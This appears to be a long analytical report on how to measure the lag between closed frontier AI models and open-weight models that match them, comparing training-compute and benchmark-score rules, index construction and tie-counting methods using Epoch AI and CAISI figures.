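Epoch AI assumed 6.6 GiB of working memory, enough for about 8,000 tokens of text, and 2 GiB of overhead. (A GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) On the older RTX 4090, which has about 22.4 GiB, this leaves 13.8 GiB for the weights. Compressed to roughly 4 bits, each weight takes up 0.54 bytes on average, so about 27 billion fit. The same arithmetic gives about 42 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch AI set its limits at 28 billion for the 4090 and 40 billion for the 5090.

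It then collected scores for the best open models under those limits and for the frontier as a whole. For each of four measures, it fitted one straight line to the small models' record scores over time and another to the frontier's, then calculated the average distance between the lines in months.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
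| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

For example, the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B on 15 July 2025, and it scored 74 on the science test GPQA Diamond. The first frontier model to reach that level was o1, on 5 December 2024, with a score of 75. The lag was therefore 222 days, or 7.3 months, which is very close to the average for the test.

The three shorter averages are weaker evidence for one another than they seem, because the Artificial Analysis index already includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a separate measure based on human votes, and its lag is five months longer than any of the others. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, which would produce this pattern. But the lag on LM Arena was shrinking,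 since small models were gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

The memory assumption also tends to shorten the measured lag. Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens per answer, which would take about 15 GiB of working memory instead of 6.6. On an RTX 5090 that leaves room for only about 25 billion weights, so EXAONE 4.0 32B no longer fits. Users can reduce the working memory, or keep part of a larger model in the computer's ordinary memory if they accept slower answers. The scores come from leaderboards and developers' reports, so they may not reflect any quality lost by compressing the weights.

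*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed frontier in June 2026, so the full wait from the first closed model at that level would be about 21 months, nearly twice the top of Epoch AI's range. The two figures don't contradict each other, because Osman's is a prediction about one model and Epoch AI's is an average over past ones. But Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is an unreliable guide to when people will run today's best models at home.

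### Matching the dates to the question

Each pair of dates answers a different question, and some of the answers for a single model are months apart.

| Question | Start | Stop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did rivals need once they knew what was possible? | Target's announcement or paper | Follower's first credible score | GPT-2: about six months |
| How far apart were the developers' abilities? | End of target's training | End of follower's training | GPT-4: starts in August 2022, stop date not public |
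| When could customers switch to a rival's service? | Target's general release | Follower's API launch | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 52 days |
| When could anyone download an equal? | Target's general release | Release of follower's weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days |
| When could someone run an equal at home? | Target's general release | First match that fits on one card | 6 to 12 months, in 2025 |

Choosing the start date takes extra care if the follower learned from the target's outputs. A rival can start working on a published idea as soon as the paper is out, but it can't distil a model until it has access to that model. If the developer announces the target model and opens the API four months later, a lag counted from the announcement includes four months in which distillation was impossible.

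Defenders need another pair of start and stop dates. They can begin preparing when they first have access to test the target model, which may be during limited access, well before general release. Their preparation time ends when an attacker can run a model that matches the target, not just download one.

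## Should the match be made on training compute or on benchmark scores?

A follower can match its target on training compute, meaning that its developer used as much computing power to train it, or on benchmark scores. For OpenAI's GPT-4, both rules give a lag of about 16 months. For GPT-5, an open-weight model passed its score after about eight months, but no open-weight model with a published estimate of training compute has matched GPT-5's.

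### Estimating training compute

Most developers of closed models don't publish a total, so analysts have to work one out. If they know the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, they use

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training works out how to adjust the weight, which gives the 6 in the formula. Only active parameters count because many models are "mixtures of experts", which use a fraction of their weights for any one token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its weights for every token, so Epoch AI calculates its training compute as 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DBRX, a mixture of experts from Databricks, uses 36 billion weights per token and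 was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which gives 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

If analysts know more about the hardware, they use

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run actually achieves, typically 30% to 45% in Epoch AI's estimates.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3 70B to estimate its training compute in two ways. Multiplying 6 FLOP per parameter per token by 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI also multiplied 6.4 million chip-hours by a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 43%, which gives 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The second estimate is more than 50% higher than the first, and Epoch AI used their geometric mean, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. For the older Llama 2 70B, the two methods agree to within 10%.

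Estimates for closed models are much less certain. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from a newspaper report that training had cost less than €20 million. It divided that sum by a rental price of €1.90 per chip-hour, assumed 30% utilisation, and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For Z.ai's GLM-4, it relied on someone else's guess of 200 billion weights and allowed for a tenfold error in either direction. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25.

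When an open model is compared with a closed one, most of the uncertainty about training compute comes from the closed model, which is the target. Anyone can count the weights of a downloadable model, and its developer has often published the number of training tokens too.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI used both measures in a November 2024 study of the lag between open and closed models. Ben Cottier, who had earlier worked out GPT-3's replication lags, led the study. According to TIME, the researchers compared the benchmark results and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They included compute because it had historically been a good proxy for capability.

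The study defined openness loosely. Its leading open model was Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta had not released the training data or training code, and the model's licence prohibited some uses, including military ones. Llama did not meet the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition.

The study's headline lag of about a year was a poor estimate of the lag on any particular task, because lags on individual tasks ranged from 5 to 22 months.

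*Beyond the Binary* notes that the researchers expected the gap to close rapidly, and TIME suggested that Meta's next model, Llama 4, could narrow it further. The gap did narrow, but not because of Meta, whose Llama 4 fell short of expectations when it came out in April 2025. By then DeepSeek had released V3 and R1, which used about a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Open-weight models were catching up on benchmark scores with less training compute than Meta had used in 2024.

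### GPT-4, where both rules give 16 months

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B a little over 16 months later, on 23 July 2024. According to Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored higher on the ECI, at 129.1 against 126.0. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the Llama model also took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

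The agreement is partly luck. If GPT-4's true compute was at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, Llama 3 70B had nearly matched it by 18 April 2024, a lag of 13 months. If it was at the top, neither Llama 3.1 405B nor any other open-weight model for which Epoch AI gives a figure has matched it, more than three years after GPT-4's release. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, may have been the first match on compute, after 15 months, because its 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP is below the central estimate for GPT-4 but well inside the interval.

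The score lag depends on which version of GPT-4 is the target. OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and the update scored lower on the ECI, at 121.8. Llama 3 70B beat that score in April 2024, and Google's Gemma 2 27B beat it in June with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. If the updated version is the target, the match on scores came three months before Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-4 on compute.

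The two rules diverge much more for DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024. It scored 133.1, seven points above the original GPT-4, but used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Matching on compute alone would imply that DeepSeek had not yet reproduced a model from early 2023, which anyone who had used both models would find hard to believe.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, where they disagree

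GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and its ECI score is exactly 150 because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, so the score lag is 256 days, or a little over eight months. K2.6's lead is small compared with the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's interval is 146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5 and 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released 13 days before K2.6, scored 0.06 points below GPT-5.

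Measured by training compute, the lag for GPT-5 has not yet ended. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and its largest figure for any open-weight model is still 3.8 × 10^25, for Llama 3.1 405B. When Epoch AI published its comparison on 29 May 2026, the lag had lasted almost ten months.

Kimi K3, which followed in July, probably didn't close the gap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion weights, mostly divided among 896 experts, 16 of which process each token. If nearly all the weights are in the experts, about 50 billion are active for each token. The model would then have needed about 220 trillion training tokens to reach 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 110 trillion if the active share is twice as large. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion. This is only a rough check that leaves out any compute used after the main training run.

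The target's compute is the less reliable figure, because Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. If the true number is 43% lower, Llama 3.1 405B used as much compute a year before GPT-5 came out. The compute lag would then be minus 12 months, even though Llama scored 21 points lower. The estimate could well be that far off, since Epoch AI allowed for a factor-of-ten error in its GLM-4 estimate.

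GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, is the clearest case of disagreement.

| Target | Open-weight match on compute | Open-weight match on ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months | Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months |
| GPT-4.5 | Open gap in May 2026 | DeepSeek-R1, minus 38 days |
| GPT-5 | Open gap in May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, about 8 months |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, ten times as much as Llama 3.1 405B and more than a hundred times as much as R1. Yet R1 scored 139.9 to GPT-4.5's 137.7, and was available to download 38 days before GPT-4.5 came out. The comparison somewhat favors R1, because R1 reasons at length before answering and GPT-4.5 doesn't. But GPT-5, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4.5, also scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates.

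### How fast the compute bill falls

The main reason the two rules drift apart is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to reach a fixed score after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is what the target's developer used. Turned round, the formula gives the time until a developer with a smaller budget C can reach the same score:

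t = ln(C₀ / C) / ln g

Moonshot AI provides a recent value for g. It says changes to the architecture, data and training methods made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which was a year older. At that rate, a result that needs 100 units of compute today will need 40 in a year and 16 in two. Part of the gain comes from Attention Residuals, a change in how the model's layers pass information to one another. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a model with one version of this change matched a standard one on 20% less training compute. That is a 1.25-fold gain, so the other changes account for the remaining factor of two.

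GPT-4's training compute was about 6.4 times DeepSeek-V3's (2.1 × 10^25 / 3.3 × 10^24). With g = 2.5, the formula gives a wait of ln 6.4 / ln 2.5, or about two years. DeepSeek took 1.8 years and beat GPT-4's score by seven points, so the formula does fairly well here. But the predicted wait ranges from one year to 2.8 years across the 90% interval for GPT-4's compute.

Matching on training compute works badly for GPT-5. Epoch AI has no compute figure for Kimi K2.6, but it estimates that the previous version, K2.5, used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2, 1.8 points below it. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year, they would have reduced it by a factor of 1.5 in that time. That leaves a factor of about seven in the compute gap unexplained.

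Several explanations are possible. The estimate for GPT-5 may be far too high, Moonshot may have learned from other developers' models through distillation, or K2.5 may do better on benchmarks than on other work. The efficiency rate is also doubtful. It is Moonshot's figure for its own models, and a company that adopts methods its rivals already use will improve faster than the field as a whole. The rate could also be too low for this purpose if it leaves out gains from later stages of training.

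Extra compute also buys less than one might expect. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, asks why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google haven't pulled further ahead of open models when they have vastly more resources. It suggests that the relationship between compute and performance may be log-linear, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

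A developer with ten times its rival's compute then leads by b points, and the lead stays at b for as long as the ratio stays at ten, however large both budgets become. GPT-4.5 had 18 times GPT-4's compute and scored 11.8 points more, which gives a crude value for b of about nine. Some of that gain must have come from two years of better methods, so nine is probably too high for compute alone. At nine points per factor of ten, a steady sevenfold advantage in compute would produce a constant gap of about eight points, the size of the gap Epoch AI found in early 2026.

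### What the estimate leaves out

The 6ND formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It was a better guide to ability when pretraining made up nearly all of training. DeepSeek's models show how much later training can now change a model's ability.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
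| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 137.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |

DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 13 points higher than V3 had a year earlier, with 27% more compute. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by less than that, with 18 times GPT-4's compute. R1 added nearly seven points to V3's score with about 6% more compute, mostly through reinforcement learning. Matching on compute would make V3 and V3.2 near equals, although their scores differ by more than those of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

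The compute used for reinforcement learning is also harder for outsiders to estimate than the compute used for pretraining, because it depends on how many attempts the model generated and how long they were. Developers seldom publish either figure, though they often publish how much text they used for pretraining.

A model's score can also rise with more inference compute, which is the compute it uses when it answers, as with o1. In October 2025, Epoch AI scored Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several settings, and its training compute was the same in all of them.

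| Reasoning allowed | ECI |
|---|---|
| None | 136.2 |
| 16,000 tokens | 138.2 |
| 32,000 tokens | 139.0 |
| 64,000 tokens | 139.1 |

The three points between the top and bottom rows are more than 40% of the seven-point gap that Epoch AI then reported between open-weight models and the frontier. A score comparison can therefore also mislead if the target answers immediately and the follower has 64,000 tokens to think, although most of the benefit in this case came from the first 16,000. A fair match rule should state how much reasoning each model may do.

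Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says that a model can be made stronger with more size and data or with more inference compute, and that open models had lately relied mostly on inference compute. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the two most recent breaks in the trend of AI progress had nothing to do with model size. A lag based on pretraining compute would have missed both. The first was the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The second, which scaling01 considers more debatable, came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when models became much better at working as agents.

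Some developers also deliberately use more training compute than they need for a given score. In its 2022 Chinchilla research, DeepMind worked out how best to divide a fixed training budget between a larger model and more text. Developers of open-weight models now train smaller models on much more text than that division calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in these models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent ones use about 20 times more data per parameter than Chinchilla recommends. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in ability because one developer wanted lower running costs.

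### Choosing between them

The best argument for compute is that training on benchmark questions, or on questions very like them, raises a model's score without making the model generally better, but hardly changes its compute total. Compute also has no maximum, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once most models get nearly everything right. And the unit stays the same from year to year, so GPT-3 and GPT-5 can go on one chart even if they have no test in common.

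Matching on training compute also gives some indication of what a developer can do next, which scores don't measure. Epoch AI notes that developers with less compute find it harder to run experiments, train larger models and serve many users. A company that matches GPT-5's score on a small budget may not be able to produce its next model as quickly as OpenAI or offer it to as many people. The compute lag is the right measure for a government that wants to know which companies or countries can afford to train at the frontier, provided that someone can get better compute figures for closed models.

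For most other purposes, training compute is the wrong measure. A customer choosing a model has no reason to care that R1 took a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute, and neither does someone who plans to misuse it. A follower's compute total can also leave out training that its model benefited from. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash by distilling a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI remarks that Flash therefore implicitly includes Pro's training compute. The same reasoning applies to a follower that learns from a rival's model, except that the rival paid for the earlier training.

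Matching on compute rather than benchmark scores can reverse the policy advice. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME in 2024 that if the gap between open and closed models keeps widening, regulators can worry less about open models, because any danger will appear first in closed ones, which are easier to regulate. If the gap narrows, they have to think much harder about open models. Since then, the gap has widened on compute, with GPT-4.5 trained on ten times as much as the largest open-weight model. On scores it has narrowed, from about a year in Epoch AI's 2024 study to three or four months in its later ones. Regulators who relied on compute would therefore have worried less about open-weight models while those models were catching up on scores.

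Replication lag should therefore be measured to the date when the follower matches the target's benchmark scores, and reported with an estimate of each model's training compute and the uncertainty in that estimate. A match achieved with similar compute needs little explanation. If a follower matches its target within six months using a tenth of the compute, as Kimi K2.5 nearly did with GPT-5, evaluators should retest it on questions its developer has never seen.

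## How do many benchmark scores become one number of months?

A follower rarely catches its target on every benchmark at once. On release, DeepSeek's R1 beat o1-preview in maths but did worse on short factual questions. To get a single lag from results like these, analysts time how long followers take to match each score, merge the benchmarks into an index, or fit trend lines to the best models and measure the distance between the lines.

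For the first five months of 2026, Epoch AI's scores give a lag between open-weight and closed models of four, six or seven months, depending on the calculation.

### Timing each score level

Threshold timing needs almost no statistics. The analyst picks a set of scores on a benchmark, say every five percentage points, and measures the time from when a closed model first reaches each score to when an open-weight model does. The analysis of 17 tests that gave the 130-day lag between o1-preview and R1 uses this method, collecting about 110 lags and smoothing them into a curve over time.

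The same method works on an index. The table below applies it to the ECI scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, with a threshold every five points.

| ECI threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Qwen2-72B, 7 June 2024 | 14.8 months |
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | Phi-4, 12 December 2024 | 5.7 months |
| 135 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.3 months |
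| 140 | o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), 28 May 2025 | 5.3 months |
| 145 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | 6.7 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 8.0 months |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | 7.5 months |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | Open gap, 4.3 months so far |

The seven completed lags average 7.5 months. Without the long wait for a match to GPT-4, they average a little over six.

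Small changes in score can change these lags a lot. In the version of the index that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowly passed 145 in March 2025 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed it in July, a lag of four months. By September, Epoch AI had refitted the index. Neither model's score fell by much more than a point, but both were now just below 145. The lag is now measured from o3 to Kimi K2 Thinking, and it is 6.7 months.

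Missing results cause a similar problem. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-preview beat o1-preview in maths before R1 did, but it has no ECI score, so it can't count as the model that caught up in any of these measurements. The analysis of the 17 tests discarded a crossing if an untested model would probably have got there much sooner. That is sensible, but it makes the result depend partly on guesses about untested models.

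Threshold lags also tend to be longer than frontier lags. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, the model crossed 155, a level that closed models had reached 7.5 months earlier. K3 scored 157.3, which no closed model had reached until GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026, 4.7 months before K3's weights. The threshold lag of 7.5 months is how long the gap at 155 lasted, and the frontier lag of 4.7 months is how far behind K3 was when it closed that gap. On a single scale, the threshold lag can't be shorter than the frontier lag, because the leading models reach a lower score no later than a higher one.

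### Putting every test on one scale

A single benchmark can't track models for long. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score close to the maximum. An index avoids this problem by placing easy and hard tests on a common scale.

The usual tool is item response theory (IRT), which comes from psychological testing, where students answer exam questions of varying difficulty. Its simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The probability that the model answers correctly is

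p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers.

This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. In an invented example, a model called Elm takes only an easy test, in which every question has a difficulty of 0, and a model called Gorse takes only a hard test. Both score 50%. A third model, Fir, takes both tests and scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one.

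- Elm's ability is 0, because it gets half the easy questions right.
- Fir's ability is 1, because it gets 73% of them right.
- The hard questions have a difficulty of 2, because Fir gets only 27% of them right.
- Gorse's ability is also 2, because it gets half the hard questions right.

Gorse is therefore two units better than Elm, but that conclusion depends entirely on Fir. If Fir had been lucky and scored 50% on the hard test, the hard questions would have a difficulty of 1, and Gorse's ability would also fall to 1. Real indexes have many linking models, so one lucky score matters less, but errors still spread from one model's score to another's.

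CAISI (2026) used the one-parameter formula to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. It fitted the formula to results from 35 models on individual tasks from 16 benchmarks, then converted ability into points so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

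CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and maths. In its main comparison of nine benchmarks, the one abstract-reasoning test therefore counted as much as the three maths tests together. V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on each maths test, but scored only 46% on abstract reasoning and 32% on cyber, compared with GPT-5.5's 79% and 71%. If each benchmark counted equally, abstract reasoning and cyber would make up 22% of the total instead of 40%, and V4 would probably look closer to the frontier.

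ECI uses a related formula but fits it to each model's overall score on a benchmark, not to single questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the formula as a sigmoid with a slope as well as a difficulty:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The slope matters because some tests saturate much faster than others. A model needs to gain about 22 ECI points to go from 10% to 90% on a test with a slope of 0.2, but only about nine on a test with a slope of 0.5. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with shallow slopes can distinguish between models over a wider range of ability.

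Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in this way to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a gap of eight points means little in itself. A lag in months is more robust, because doubling every score wouldn't change the date on which one model passed another. The method uses no information about dates or compute, so it doesn't assume steady progress. Even so, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, reports that capability has risen linearly over time.

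CAISI needs the result of every task, which limits how many models it can cover, but it controlled the software around each model and how much text the model could process. Epoch AI can use existing results for many more models, but testers may have produced those results under different conditions.

Updating an index can also change old lags. In Epoch AI's October 2025 version, Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 134.8, a level that closed models had first reached with o1-mini, ten months before K2's release in July 2025. In the May 2026 version, the same model scored 140.6. The first closed model at that level was o1, so K2's lag fell to less than seven months. Anyone comparing lags from different years should recalculate the old ones on the latest version of the index.

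A more basic objection is that one number may not be enough to describe a model's ability. If a follower leads in maths and trails in science, an index puts it in the middle, which may not describe its ability in either field. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* replaces the single ability with four, which would in principle allow four separate lags. Epoch AI keeps the general scale but also publishes ECI scores for software engineering and maths. A single number is good enough for following the whole field over several years, but the lag on hacking tests is more useful to someone worried about hacking.

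### Reading the lag off a trend line

Whether the scores come from one benchmark or an index, an analyst can fit a straight line to the leaders' record scores and ask when that line passed the follower's score. If the leaders' line is score = a + b × date, then for a follower that scores s on date d,

lag = d − (s − a) / b

CAISI fitted one line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, and found that the American line was about eight months ahead. Comparing two models directly gives nearly the same gap, since CAISI judged V4 to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8.5 months before V4.

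If both lines are equally steep, the lag is the same at every score. If the followers' line is less steep, the lag grows over time, so a single number describes the lag at only one moment.

Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found that scores rose 14 points a year. The table uses the September 2026 index to compare lags behind that line with lags behind the first closed model to reach the same score.

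| Open-weight model | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag behind that model | Lag behind the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 months | 2.2 months |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 months | 4.1 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 7.3 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 7.6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months | 8.6 months |
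| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.7 months | 5.5 months |

The trend line gives the longer lag every time, by up to 2.6 months, because it rises every day, while the real frontier stays flat between releases and then jumps. The line reached Kimi K2.6's score at the end of August 2025, but no closed model did until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November. The trend-line lag is closer to what an observer would find on an average day. The lag behind an actual model is measured on the follower's release date, when that lag is smallest.

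A trend line is less sensitive than a threshold to any one model's score, but it relies on steady progress. The frontier gained only six points a year before reasoning models arrived, so a single line through the whole period since 2023 would fit poorly both before and after their arrival. Individual models also score above or below the line. In June 2026, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record-setting model ran from three points below the line (about 2.6 months of progress) to five points above it (about 4.2 months).

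### Does a near tie count?

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate compares actual models, not trend lines, and repeats the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day in question, and the published figure is the average lag over all the days.

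If near ties don't count, anyone can do the calculation by hand from the scores in Epoch AI's table.

| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First closed model with a higher score | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 273 days |
| 27 January – 19 April | Kimi K2.5, then GLM-5.1 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 214 days |
| 20 April – 28 May | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 172 days |

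The lag was 255 days on 19 April and fell to 153 the next day, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6. The average over the 148 days is 213 days, or 7.0 months. Epoch AI reports a lag of six months under this strict rule, and its description of the method doesn't explain the difference.

Its headline figure is four months because it counts a near tie as catching up. It identifies near ties with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data collected. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the index to each set. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits.

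Each comparison uses both models' scores from the same refit. One unusual result can push several models' scores up or down together, as with Fir and Gorse, and comparing scores within a refit cancels much of that shared error.

The 5% rule favors followers because it treats a model as equal unless there is strong evidence that it's worse. Such evidence is hardest to get for models with few test results, so sparse data can shorten the measured lag. With a 95% rule, an open-weight model would have to be almost certainly better than its target, and the lag would be longer than under the strict rule. The four-month figure is best read as the shortest lag that the scores don't rule out. Six or seven months is a better central estimate.

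The score gap also points to the higher figure. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points over the same period, and at 14 points a year,

8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which converts to between 6.0 and 9.4 months. At the older rate of six points a year, an 8-point gap would equal 16 months.

The change of pace is a particular problem for Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months and about 7 points, because it covers January 2023 to October 2025, a period that includes both rates. Seven points convert to six months at the newer rate and 14 months at the older one. The rise from three months in October to four in May isn't good evidence that open-weight models were falling behind, although Epoch AI describes the May figure as slightly larger. Epoch AI refitted the index in between, and the October figure is an average over almost three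 years, while the May figure is an average over only five months. Open-weight models set only a few records in those five months, so one release a few weeks earlier or later could have changed the average noticeably.

### Four lags for o3

The choices of dates and tie rule can change the measured lag more together than either does alone. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and opened it to API customers on 16 April 2025. On the May 2026 index, o3 scored 147.3. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close in July 2025, at 145.8, and Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to score higher, at 148.2 in January 2026.

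| Start of the clock | Near tie: Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 25 July 2025 | Higher score: Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API release, 16 April 2025 | 3.3 months | 9.4 months |
| Announcement, 20 December 2024 | 7.1 months | 13.2 months |

The longest lag is four times the shortest, for one target on one index.

A different tie rule would change which model counts as the follower. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.8 points below o3 in December 2025, so a rule that allows a one-point difference gives a lag of 7.5 months from o3's API release. Some readers of charts apply a looser rule by eye and call two models equal if their error bars overlap. By that rule, the original DeepSeek-R1 would match o3 on the May index, although it scored 7.4 points lower and came out 12 weeks before customers could use o3.

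The error bars are misleading here because they include uncertainty that all the models share. In September, Epoch AI published much narrower intervals. Among these, neither R1's interval nor that of its May 2025 update overlaps with o3's, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking is the earliest open-weight model whose interval does. It is therefore a reasonable candidate for a near tie, but only the paired refits could show whether it passes the 5% rule.

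Of the four lags, 9.4 months best measures how long it took before people could download a model at least as good as the one OpenAI was selling. The two lags that start in December are also weaker because the ECI score belongs to the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April, and the version it announced in December may not have been equally good.

### Looking back and looking ahead

A completed lag spans a period, so it has no single obvious date. GPT-5 reached a score of 150 in August 2025, and GLM-5.1 reached the same score eight months later. A backward-looking analysis dates this lag to April 2026, when the gap closed, and a forward-looking one dates it to August 2025, when the gap opened.

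Frontier lags are backward-looking, but defenders usually want to know how long the next match will take. That forward-looking lag isn't known for recent targets because nobody has matched them yet. The table shows the latest record-setting closed models on the September 2026 index.

| Target | Release | First open-weight model to match its score | Wait by 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 243 days |
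| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 182 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Kimi K3 | 251 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 228 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 172 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None | 180 days and rising |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | None | 131 days and rising |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | None | 84 days and rising |

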